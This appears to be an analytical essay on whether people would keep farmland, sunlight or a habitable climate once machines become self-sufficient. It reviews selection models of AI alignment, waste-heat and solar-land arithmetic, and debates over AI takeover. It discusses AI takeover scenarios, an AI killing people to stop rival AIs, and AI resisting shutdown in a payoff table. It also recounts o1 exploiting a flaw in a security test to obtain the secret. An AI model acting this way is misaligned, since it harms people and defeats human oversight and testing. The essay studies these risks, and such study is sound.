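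Supply chains are still far from fully automated in 2026, so the exception Richards and colleagues make for full automation does not yet apply. Their confidence that it will stay remote is harder to justify, given how fast humanoid robot production is growing. The number of people whose loss would stop AI production, which Cotra wants someone to track, would be a better guide than robot shipments. She can only guess at it now because nobody has mapped which steps still need human labor.

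### Why needing people might make AI helpful

Even an AI that needs people may gain nothing by helping them. If helpful AI makes people richer, those people may also buy chips and electricity for unhelpful AI. Lo and Zhao therefore ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour the helpful ones.

The model's unit of AI is the instance, a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts roughly three months to a year. In each cycle, an instance is either aligned, spending a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people such as public health, or self-directed, spending everything on making more copies. "Aligned" here describes only behaviour. Lineages that grow faster become more common whether or not the AI cares about people or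 plans anything.

Instances that share weights, chips or a power supply can all fail together. In the model, a lineage fails this way with probability $p$ in each cycle, and its instances cannot multiply again until they are restored. People have a capacity $h_H$ to restore them, and the lineage has a capacity $h_A$ to restore itself. People restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. The targeting accuracy $s$ is 1 if people help only the instances that helped them, and one-half if they make no distinction.

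Helping people is therefore a kind of insurance. It slows a lineage down in normal cycles but brings it more help after a failure. Growth compounds, so a lineage that is wiped out once has lost everything, however fast it was growing before. Selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, and that lineage often mixes the two behaviours. If restoration is the only reward people offer, and $s$ is above one-half, the favoured share of aligned behaviour is

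$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_H},$$

or the nearest end of the range from 0 to 1 if the formula gives a value outside it. The term $p/c$ is the value of the insurance. The formula then subtracts something for human help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and something for the AI's ability to recover without help.

People may need more aligned behaviour than selection provides. Let $b$ be how much aligned activity adds to human population growth, and $d$ how much self-directed activity takes away, for each unit of influence that AI has. That influence rises as AI becomes more numerous relative to people, up to some limit $E$. If the human population would grow at rate $g$ without AI, the share it needs to avoid eventual decline is

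$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{d - g/E}{b + d}.$$

If AI's influence has no limit, $g/E$ is zero and the required share is just $d/(b+d)$.

### A case with numbers

Suppose that each cycle has a 2 percent chance of a shared failure and that alignment costs 10 percent of an instance's resources. People target their help perfectly and offer no other reward. The formula becomes

$$f^* = 0.2 - 0.98\,\frac{h_A}{h_H}.$$

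Suppose also that people need a share of 0.1 to survive. If AI's influence has no limit, a unit of aligned activity then helps people nine times as much as a unit of self-directed activity harms them.

| AI's own recovery capacity, relative to the human one | Favoured aligned share | Enough for people? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Barely |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | No |
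| 0.20 | 0.004 | No |
| 0.25 | 0 | No |

Among lineages that cannot recover from a failure on their own, the most successful is aligned a fifth of the time. It grows 2 percent more slowly than a purely self-directed lineage in normal cycles, but the self-directed lineage disappears at the first shared failure. A fully aligned lineage also does badly, because alignment slows its growth by 10 percent in every cycle. If they start out equal, the partly aligned lineage ends up about 13 times as large as the fully aligned one after 50 cycles with one failure.

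AI stays aligned enough for people to survive only until its capacity to repair itself reaches about 0.10 of people's capacity to repair it, though some alignment remains until about 0.20. AI would reach both limits while people were still several times better at repairing it than it was. Between the limits, AI still helps people, but their numbers eventually fall towards zero if AI can grow faster without human help than people would grow without AI. An observer who saw AI doing useful things for people could easily miss this danger.

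Mistakes in targeting make the outlook worse. In this example, even if the AI cannot recover by itself, people must target their help with more than 85.5 percent accuracy for any alignment to survive, and with more than 91.5 percent accuracy to survive themselves.

### How the incentive could fade

A lineage can spend resources on its own ability to recover instead of on helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours no investment in self-repair as long as helping people gives more protection per unit of resources. Once self-repair gives more, alignment drops abruptly to zero.

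Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less help as the population grows. In the numerical example, an AI population whose own capacity started at 0.05 of human capacity would reach the survival limit after roughly doubling, and would lose almost all its alignment after doubling again. This applies only to repairs that take time or parts for each machine, because a software patch can restore every copy at once.

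People could also stop targeting their help, because checking how each AI behaved takes effort while everyone shares the benefit of better-behaved AI. If those who check gain nothing extra, selection in the model favours people who leave the checking to others, until nobody does it. The practice can survive only if checkers gain something extra and enough people follow it for AI to respond. A law that paid for inspections might avoid this result, since human institutions can change faster than inherited behaviour.

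### The assumptions behind the limits

The limits of 0.10 and 0.20 depend heavily on people offering no reward except restoration. With perfect targeting, people could make full alignment the best policy by giving each aligned instance a bonus worth 10 percent of its normal output, enough to make up for what it gives up by helping. This would work no matter how well the AI could repair itself. But the total bonus would grow with the AI population, and people could provide it only while they had something AI could use.

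The limits also assume that the instances in a lineage act independently, so some can help people while others do not. Copies of one model may behave much more alike. If they all acted the same way in each cycle, selection would favour either complete alignment or none. In the numerical case, it would favour complete alignment only if the AI's own recovery capacity were below about 0.6% of the human capacity.

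Assuming a required share of 0.1 also favors people. If aligned activity did only as much good as self-directed activity did harm, and AI's influence had no limit, people would need a share of 0.5. In this example, selection could not produce a share that high even if AI could not repair itself.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values to see how much such choices matter. In every combination, the AI could not restore itself and people offered it no other reward. People got the share they needed in only 2.4 percent of them. When Lo and Zhao shifted four of the ranges together in people's favour, with more frequent failures, alignment that took fewer resources, more accurate targeting and a lower required share, the figure rose to 99.7 percent. Nobody has measured these quantities, so neither figure is a probability of human survival.

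The model also simplifies by mostly assuming that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours, although the adjustment could take many human generations. A superintelligence would not have to wait for selection. It might see that it needed its repairers and protect them, or it might build its own repair systems early so that it no longer needed them.

### A race, and a case people cannot lose completely

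In the numerical case, people's ability to repair AI stays fixed. Lo and Zhao also simulate a version in which that ability grows with the human population. A larger population then makes human help more valuable, which favours alignment and lets the population grow further. A shrinking population can have the opposite effect, making human help less valuable and alignment less favoured, so that the population shrinks further.

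This simulation uses different values from the earlier case, with a 10 percent chance of failure, a 20 percent alignment penalty, targeting accuracy of 0.98 and a required share of 0.32. Alignment starts below the required share, but AI is still scarce enough for people to multiply. The outcome depends on whether alignment rises far enough before AI becomes numerous. It did so within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs, each with a random sequence of failures.

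The AI suffered five shared failures during the first human generation in one run that people won, but only one in a run that they lost. More failures gave people more time, because each one cut the AI population while the human population kept growing. If the model is right, making AI more reliable could leave people worse off, at least while human capacity is still small.

Lo and Zhao prove that an AI that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive the human population to zero, even if it is too self-directed for people to thrive. This is the result most favourable to Butler. As human numbers fall, people can repair less, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI. Its influence then shrinks and people recover. In one simulation the two populations go through this cycle, and AI multiplies again once there are enough people to maintain it.

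The proof requires AI's influence on people to have an upper limit, and AI's own recovery capacity to be exactly zero. The model understates how much AI relies on people today, because AI in the model multiplies in normal cycles without human help, whereas real data centres need people all the time. The model also makes human survival look too likely, because it treats the population as a quantity that can become very small and still grow back. A few hundred scattered survivors could die out from inbreeding or a bad winter. An AI that did not intend to harm anyone could then kill off the only people able to repair it, and fail soon afterwards.

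## Competition for energy, land and a habitable climate

Even if machines no longer needed people and nobody would pay for human work, people could still live on whatever the machines left alone, as most gorillas now live on what humans have left alone. They would need farmland and a habitable climate. Machines might take the farmland, or leave it alone but ruin the climate.

### What people and machines need

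People need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines need energy, minerals and a way to get rid of heat.

| | People | Machines | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and sunlight | Soil and rain for crops | Open ground for solar panels, mines and factories | Flat, sunny farmland |
| Water | Fresh water for drinking and crops | Cooling and chip-making, though air or seawater can do some of the cooling | Rivers and aquifers near industry |
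| Minerals | Fertilizer, and metal for tools | Silicon, aluminium, copper and many rarer elements | Mainly metals |
| Air | Oxygen, with very little poison | No need for oxygen, which corrodes metal | None |
| Temperature | Mild throughout life | A wide range, though cooling is easier in the cold | Neither gains from a hotter planet |

Machines would compete with people directly for land, water and metal. Their industry could also change the air and the mild weather, even though machines would not compete with people for either.

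### The case for separation

In *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay written with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi expects people and machines to occupy different places, much as trees and grass do on a mountain. Trees outcompete grass where they can shade it, but grass grows above the treeline, where trees cannot survive. Solar panels work best on flat, dry, sunny land such as the Sahara and central Australia, where few people have ever lived. They work poorly under tropical cloud and beyond about 60 degrees of latitude. Bardi argues that AIs with a limited supply of minerals would put their panels where each one collects the most light, in deserts and especially in space.

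People would keep most of the remaining land. Bardi expects the machines to mine whatever ore is left, so people would probably be poorer than now. A smaller human population might have to live by farming and by recycling metal from the ruins of the old civilization. Humans would be displaced from some niches but would still have cloudy land as a refuge.

Some of Bardi's figures are doubtful. He is right that sunlight in space near Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, but he puts the best sites on the ground at 200 watts, and the sunniest deserts average 250 to 300. His own figures make space about seven times better, yet he raises the ratio to "ten or fifteen" without showing how. Compared with the sunniest deserts, the ratio is nearer five. A ratio of 14 would fit a cloudy northern site that averages 100 watts. Bardi also estimates, without a source, that 30 to 40 percent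 of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. He assigns the equatorial regions to machines, although much of the equator lies under the rainforest cloud that he says panels should avoid.

A bigger problem with the treeline comparison is that trees cannot grow above the treeline at all, while solar panels still produce some power in a cloudy country. Once panels became cheap enough, machines could profitably cover cloudy land too. Bardi expects scarce minerals to prevent this, but Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in his model of an automated economy, so even a steep rise in its cost would slow growth only a little.

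Whether deserts could supply enough energy depends on how large the machine economy grows. A panel that converts a fifth of desert sunlight yields about 50 watts per square metre, so an area the size of California could supply all the energy civilization uses now. Sixty times as much energy would take 24 million square kilometres, or about two and a half Saharas. Doubling that again would take 48 million square kilometres, roughly the area of all the world's farmland and pasture. Panels twice as efficient would delay each stage by only one doubling. Machines could therefore plausibly keep to the deserts if their economy were several times the size of today's, but not if it kept doubling on Earth.

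### Harm without a contest over land

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), considers "prepotent" AI. Deploying it would change Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. People could die as a result even if the machines had no use for their farmland. Such an AI need not be a superintelligence, just as a virus can kill a far more complex animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

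Critch and Krueger's human fragility argument starts from the conditions people need to survive, including oxygen, liquid water, an absence of poisons, low radiation, suitable air pressure and temperature, and complex, digestible food. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, so a machine economy could push one of these conditions outside the human range and keep running. Critch and Krueger think that any particular route to disaster is unlikely, but that there are so many routes that the overall danger is much higher.

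If each of those seven conditions had a 90 percent chance of staying within the range humans can survive, and the chances were independent, people would have a 48 percent chance of surviving. That chance could be close to 90 percent if one thing protected all seven conditions, such as an AI that monitored human habitats. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that does not care about people, which is the kind assumed in the test for niche displacement.

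Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would almost certainly be deadly to people. This comparison probably overstates the danger, because an AI would start with a planet that already suits people and would have to change it a great deal to make it uninhabitable. Some of the conditions people need, such as oxygen in the air, are also much harder to change than others. Burning fuel at today's rate would take tens of thousands of years to use up the oxygen, and the fuel would run out long before that.

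They do not estimate the odds. They accept that great care and coordination might keep a prepotent AI within safe limits, but say it is hard to know how much care would be enough without a rigorous theory of human safety. They also ask why anyone would take the risk when AI that people could still stop might be highly beneficial.

### Would machines remake Earth to suit themselves?

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that self-sufficient machines would eventually make Earth uninhabitable for biological life, whatever goals their designers gave them. Landry and Remmelt Ellen call this argument substrate-needs convergence, and Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023) sets it out. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the idea, concludes that the only way to be safe from such machines is not to build them.

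The argument treats a machine economy as a changing population of parts. Parts wear out, so the economy has to keep making new ones, and the designs change as the machines learn. Some parts affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts of the same kind, so they become more common even if no machine intends it. Machine parts and human bodies need different conditions, so over time the surroundings drift away from what people can survive.

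Ellen gives the example of a computer chip. Making one involves melting silicon at more than 1,400 °C, and the chip then runs best when very cold, but people need to stay near room temperature all their lives. In the discussion below *The Control Problem*, Ellen adds that machines do better with little oxygen or water and that making them involves toxic chemicals.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* divides the argument into eight premises and a conclusion. Ellen and several readers agree that the argument depends mainly on the fifth premise, which holds that keeping the machines true to their original values would take more control than any system could have. The essay leaves the proof of this premise to others. One reader objected that small errors need not add up to failure, since people already run some systems with very low failure rates. Another thought that a competent superintelligence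 would devote enough effort to finding and correcting any drift from those values. Ellen answers that even a superintelligence could detect and correct only a small part of its effects on the world.

The chip example is weaker than it looks, because chip factories keep the heat inside the furnace and so can already operate near cities. Ellen concedes that machines can control temperature locally but says that countless other conditions would escape control. She does not name those conditions or estimate how fast they would change, so her argument supports at most a direction of drift. A drift over a million years would matter far less to people than one over fifty years.

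A critic in the same discussion pointed out that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but the ones that stayed would keep spreading, so Bardi's separation works only if something also restrains the machines that remain on Earth. As a counterexample, the critic cited cows in India, which most Hindus choose not to eat although they easily could. But people who survived because of similar restraint would depend on the AI's choice to keep them, so the outcome would still be global replacement.

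### The waste-heat sum

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The planet absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, while civilization uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. Releasing heat equal to 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight would mean using about 60 times as much energy as now.

The power a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. To radiate 1 percent more, Earth has to warm by only about a quarter of 1 percent. With an average surface temperature $T$ of 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, the warming is

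$$\Delta T \approx \frac{T}{4} \times \frac{\Delta P}{P} = \frac{288}{4} \times 0.01 \approx 0.7 \text{ degrees},$$

where $P$ is the absorbed sunlight and $\Delta P$ is the extra heat. This leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. If the planet responded as climate scientists expect it to respond to carbon dioxide, the eventual warming would be nearly 2 degrees.

Binder used American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could expand. He found its output could double about once a year, or closer to every two years if it ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. If energy use also doubled every two years, it would reach 60 times today's level in about 12 years, after just under six doublings.

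By year 16, energy use would be about 250 times today's and the warming about 3 degrees before feedbacks. By year 20, energy use would be about 1,000 times today's and the warming about 12 degrees, enough to make much of the land where people now live too hot to survive outdoors for part of the year. The oceans would delay the warming by decades but would not prevent it. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that even a civilization whose energy use grew by only about 1 percent a year could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

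These figures apply to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the planet, such as nuclear power or sunlight that machines collect in orbit and beam down. Burning coal or gas would warm Earth much sooner because of the carbon dioxide it releases. Solar panels on the ground, however, intercept light that would mostly have turned into heat anyway. As Balbi and Lingam explain, the panels add heat only by changing how much light the surface reflects.

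In deserts, that change could be large. Bright sand reflects perhaps a third of the sunlight that hits it, and a dark panel perhaps a tenth. Where 250 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre, the panel absorbs about 60 watts more than the sand did and produces about 50 watts of electricity. The extra heat roughly equals the useful energy, whereas a nuclear plant would release about three times as much heat as electricity. Panels would therefore warm the planet most in bright deserts, which are also the places that would best separate machines from people.

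Machines could offset the heat by reflecting more sunlight away, with mirrors in orbit or pale surfaces on the ground. They would have some reason to do so, because they run better at lower temperatures, but they could tolerate far more warming than people.

### Space before or after Earth is full

Expanding into space would relieve the shortage of land and the build-up of heat. Forethought expects matter and energy to limit the number of robots on Earth until machines can gather more of both elsewhere. It estimates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots as energy-efficient as human bodies. Supplying that energy from desert solar panels yielding 50 watts per square metre would take 200 million square kilometres, more than all the land on the planet. Farmland could therefore disappear well before machines ran out of room.

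People's prospects then depend on whether farmland or orbit is the cheaper place for more solar panels once the good deserts run out. A panel in orbit collects about 14 times as much energy as one in a cloudy northern field and about seven times as much as one on sunny farmland. If launch and maintenance made an orbital panel ten times as expensive, its energy would be cheaper than the northern field's but more expensive than the sunny farmland's. Bardi's treeline could exist after all, but it would depend on launch costs and would protect cloudy countries first.

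There might be little time for launch costs to fall. If output doubled every two years, solar panels would spread from 24 million square kilometres to an area equal to all the world's land in about five years. Forethought thinks that robots might eventually double in number within days or weeks. If output doubled every three weeks, the same expansion would take about two months.

Rivalry could lead to earlier expansion into space or to faster filling of Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes rivals competing first for Earth and then for the solar system. One of them might invest heavily in space manufacturing early, perhaps in secret, while the others were too busy surviving to do the same. But the essay also treats economic power on Earth as a means of winning the later contest, which would give rivals planning for space a reason to fill Earth faster.

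Machines in space could still harm people on Earth by blocking the Sun. The Sun emits about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, of which Earth intercepts less than a billionth. A swarm of collectors around the Sun, called a Dyson swarm, could capture much of the rest. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that self-replicating machines could take Mercury apart for building material in about 31 years. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would block the visible light that crops need. Its waste heat would still reach Earth as infrared radiation, so the planet might stay warm in the dark. The machines would lose very little sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth, but they would have to choose to leave one.

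*On Eating the Sun* predicts that within 10,000 years AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines, fuel and other supplies. It argues that mass and energy limit how much a computer can do, and that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Nobody knows how to dismantle a star, and the prediction assumes that an advanced AI would always have a use for more computing. The essay suggests that machines could first use Earth's mass for energy and computers to work out how to do it. That would destroy Earth's farmland long before the Sun was dismantled.

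## Whether a superintelligence would leave people room

Machines able to take all the farmland or sunlight would not have to take it all. They could leave a gap in a swarm of solar collectors so that sunlight still reached Earth, or expand slowly enough to keep the climate habitable. A superintelligence might hold back because it cared about people a little, or because people were useful to it. If it spared them purely out of concern, they would live at its discretion, which counts as global replacement even if they kept their farms. People who had something the AI wanted might keep a niche of their own.

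### The price of sparing people

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that spared people would probably lose more from delay than from giving up that sunlight. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, Paul Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by about a month. He thinks killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also expects a delay of less than a month and a loss of well under a billionth of the AI's resources.

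An AI would lose so little by waiting a month because most of what it could ever use lies in other galaxies. The expansion of the universe will take billions of years to carry those galaxies out of reach, and each billion years contains 12 billion months.

If an AI's preferences were as varied as ours, even slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, which is about 100 dollars a year, on preserving nature or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

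How much an AI would have to care about people to save them depends on what else it wanted. If it could reach a billion galaxies, leaving people a billionth of the total would mean giving up a whole galaxy. An AI that valued every extra star as much as the last would do this only if it cared about people more than about that galaxy. Much less concern would be enough if the AI's other wants were nearly satisfied.

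An AI that kept people alive with as few resources as possible would also not leave them Earth. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts. Even if growing their food took a hundred times as much energy, the total would be less than a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. The small energy requirement is therefore a better reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to keep a niche, because an AI that used as little as possible would create something like the settlement that lives on deliveries.

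### A small cost is not a reason to pay

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as 77 dollars is of Arnault's 170 billion, but Arnault would not send a stranger 77 dollars just because the stranger asked. Arnault does give money to charity, and Yudkowsky accepts that he would spend 77 dollars on something he wanted. The comparison is meant to show only that having the money does not make him want to spend it on any given thing. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point by noting that anyone could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones at home, but hardly anyone does.

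Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no concern for people, and no outside incentive to spare them, would let them die. The dispute is over how likely an AI is to care at all. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it human values in full. He also suspects an AI that somewhat liked humans would build an improved imitation of them. Christiano replies that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that created it, and that Soares is far too confident about the psychology of advanced AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might give AI about as much regard for people as people would have for a civilization of intelligent octopuses.

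Nobody has observed the settled preferences of a superintelligence, so high confidence on either side is hard to justify. The analogy with Arnault does not help resolve this, because it assumes an AI that does not want to save people.

An AI might also stop growing long before it needed Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky doubts this, because companies want AI that keeps working on hard problems and would replace one that was content with a single solar panel. As evidence, he cites a security test of o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. When the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, o1 found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret o1 was supposed to find. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but not a desire for unlimited energy. Still, a single AI that did want unlimited energy could take the sunlight even if all the others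 were content with little, unless they stopped it.

### People as a threat

An AI with no use for people's land might still have a reason to kill them. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares argues that killing everyone would be easier than preparing for that rival or watching clever opponents closely enough to stop them from building it.

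Christiano thinks a very powerful AI would need few resources to protect itself from people. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's body.

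An AI could also remove the threat of a rival by closing the chip factories and leaving the farms alone. People could no longer build one but could still feed themselves. This would be niche displacement if the AI had no other reason to take the land.

An AI would probably have the strongest motive to kill people while it is only a little more powerful than they are. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to find it harder to seize or keep power without killing many people. A stronger AI would have less deadly ways to protect itself, so in this respect greater capability could make people safer.

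### Taking part instead of everything

Henry Thompson's example of an uncaring AI that wants people's zinc is part of a series of four models, each of which gives people less power to protect what they have than the one before. Let $S$ be what the AI gains by taking everything at once, $E$ what it gains by trading, and $T$ what it gains by taking a moderate share. Let $s$ be the little it can take from people who have moved away or stopped producing a surplus, $I$ what it gains by ignoring people, and $P$ what it loses if they punish it.

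| What people can still do | The AI's payoffs, highest first | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | $S > E > -P$ | Trades if people would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it; otherwise steals |
| Move to a rival AI | $S > T > s > E$ | Takes a moderate share if $\delta(S-s) \ge S-T$; otherwise takes everything, and people leave |
| Produce less in future | $S > T > s > E$ | Taxes people under the same condition; otherwise takes everything |
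| Produce no surplus until the AI pays | $S > E > I > s$ | Pays in advance if $\beta \ge I/E$; otherwise ignores people |

The discount factors $\delta$ and $\beta$ measure the AI's patience on a scale from 0 to 1.

People do best when they can punish theft, because the AI then pays for what it takes. But they do not punish every theft. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI might exploit this by repeatedly stealing amounts too small to be worth punishing.

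In the second model, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people leave with part of their productive capacity. Suppose it could take 100 at once or 40 in every period. If flight reduced its later takings to zero, it would choose 40 a period as long as its discount factor $\delta$ was at least 0.6. If most people could not leave and it could still take 30 a period afterwards, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.86.

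This protection works only if the rival takes less than the local AI would. Thompson assumes it does, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. People who fled would also have to leave their farmland and mines behind, so a rival that wanted land more than workers would have little reason to welcome them.

People could not leave a single dominant AI, but it may still tax them moderately so that they keep producing a surplus. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would usually be patient enough to do this, since it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own power to tax, as some human rulers did, so that people would invest more.

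Some safety researchers have proposed building AI that cares only about the short term, because it would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful, it would have more reason to take everything immediately. Even an AI that could last a long time might take what it could now if it expected a rival to destroy it next month.

In the last model, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no stake in people's future. It would steal any surplus people produced, so they produce only what they need until the AI pays in advance for more. If trade were worth 60 to the AI and its time were worth 45 elsewhere, it would pay as long as $\beta$ was at least 0.75. People keep their promise because the AI would otherwise seize what they had.

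In this model, the AI can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but it cannot threaten them, which is a weakness. Slave-owners did not have to pay for a harvest in advance, because they could punish people who refused to work. Withholding work protects people only if threatening them would take too many of the AI's resources, or if the work is hard to do well under threat.

According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, people cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Punishment, escape or patience can each stop the AI from taking everything, but only if that factor is strong enough. In the second model, a very impatient AI still takes everything it can at once, even though people can leave afterwards.

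### Whether people's output would be worth having

In these models, patience or a chance to leave protects people only if they produce something the AI cannot get more cheaply without them. The AI cannot take the zinc mine and run it with machines in any of his models.

Let $R$ be what machines would yield in each later period if the AI took everything and put them in people's place. The AI then prefers to tax people only if

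$$\delta(S - R) \ge S - T.$$

Suppose that $S = 100$, $T = 40$, and the machines yielded 50 a period. The AI would tax people only if $\delta$ were at least 1.2. Since $\delta$ is always less than 1, the AI would replace people no matter how patient it was.

Replacement might also use up a lot of resources at first. If clearing the land and building the machines used up 90 of the 100 that the AI seized, it would gain 10 in the first period and 50 in each later one. Taxing people would bring in 40 every period. The AI would then replace people only if $\delta$ were above 0.75, so only a patient AI would do it. In Thompson's models, by contrast, patience protects people.

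Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. An AI might have better uses for its computing power than producing zinc, and so have a reason to hand the job to something cheaper. But simple machines might cost less than people, who need food and land. Yudkowsky compares the hope of buying sunlight with human goods to selling Arnault a biscuit for 77 dollars. Even if Arnault wanted one that badly, he could buy it for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky also points to the European conquest of the Americas, where land could be worth more to the newcomers than trade with its inhabitants.

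Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them a stronger incentive to find a way to pay. But an AI that needed nothing from people would have no use for the payment, however strong their incentive to make it.

His models are therefore most convincing for the period when machines still cost more than the people they would replace. Out of self-interest, an AI might then leave people most of their land and take a share of the harvest. If machines became cheaper than people, the same self-interest would lead it to take the land.

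### One superintelligence or many

In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. One is "niche density", since competitors may all survive if each can adapt to a different niche. Hanson also thought the gap would be smaller where competitors needed supplies from one another or could copy one another's methods. He gave farming and industry as examples of innovations whose benefits spread more evenly than those of earlier breakthroughs, mainly because information leaked.

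Hanson was writing about rival firms and AI projects. Several AIs might find separate niches and still leave none for people, just as several supermarkets can divide a town after the last small grocer has closed. People would benefit directly only if they could adapt to a niche that no AI could fill more cheaply. Hanson's list also includes resources that cost much less to seize and defend than they are worth, which give a further advantage to whoever seizes them first. Farmland whose owners could not defend it would be an example.

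*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* accepts Hanson's picture of many AIs that grow peacefully together, but argues that people might still fare badly. As the AIs improved, keeping people alive would become a less and less profitable use of resources. Hanson answers that people could live on what they own as long as property rights last. The essay counters that those rights might not last long, since farming peoples took land from nomads by force.

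Competition among AIs could protect people. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that one AI might stop another from exterminating people because the extermination would help its rival more than itself. Wu assumes that no AI can destroy or control the others. Even then, the AIs would have less reason to intervene if they could all take an equal share of the land.

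Rivalry between AIs could also make it much harder for them to spare people. If sparing people delayed a single dominant AI by a month, it would lose almost nothing in the long run, but a competing AI could lose everything. If machines doubled in number every three weeks, an AI that paused for a month would end up little more than a third as large as a rival that did not. An AI that cared slightly about people might therefore be unable to spare them without falling too far behind. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

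A single dominant AI would have no serious rivals, so people's fate would depend entirely on what it wanted. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that one mind can be more powerful than all others without killing people or ordering them about. If the dominant AI cared about people, they would probably be safer with it than with many competing AIs that cared just as much. If it did not care, several AIs might be safer, but only if they restrained one another and could not agree to divide what people owned.

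### Whether AI property law would include people

Several AIs might need property law to avoid fighting one another. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that relying on it would also discourage them from robbing people. If a group of AIs seized human property, each would worry that it might be next. Investment would fall, and even the AIs that took the property would find less to buy. An AI might therefore respect a farmer's title deed so that other AIs would respect its own property.

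*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, replies that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. The AIs might inspect one another's minds to check that a promise was honest, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. People could do neither, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

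The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require humans to obey them. The humans would end up in control, although nobody could predict exactly how. People have often respected property law among themselves while taking land from others, so a legal system that protects only the strong can last a long time.

Assadi's argument would be stronger if human and AI property were hard to separate. An AI that held shares in the same company as a million people could not easily confiscate those people's shares without frightening the other AI shareholders. A river valley owned only by human farmers would be much easier to seize. People who relied on this protection would therefore want claims on what the AIs owned, as well as land of their own.

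### Contracts as a basis for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want people to give AI some legal rights before it is strong enough to take whatever it likes. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI with goals of its own would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to stop it first. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, represent this conflict with illustrative payoffs:

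| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by people includes permanently shutting down the AI. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each receives 1,000, although each would have received 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

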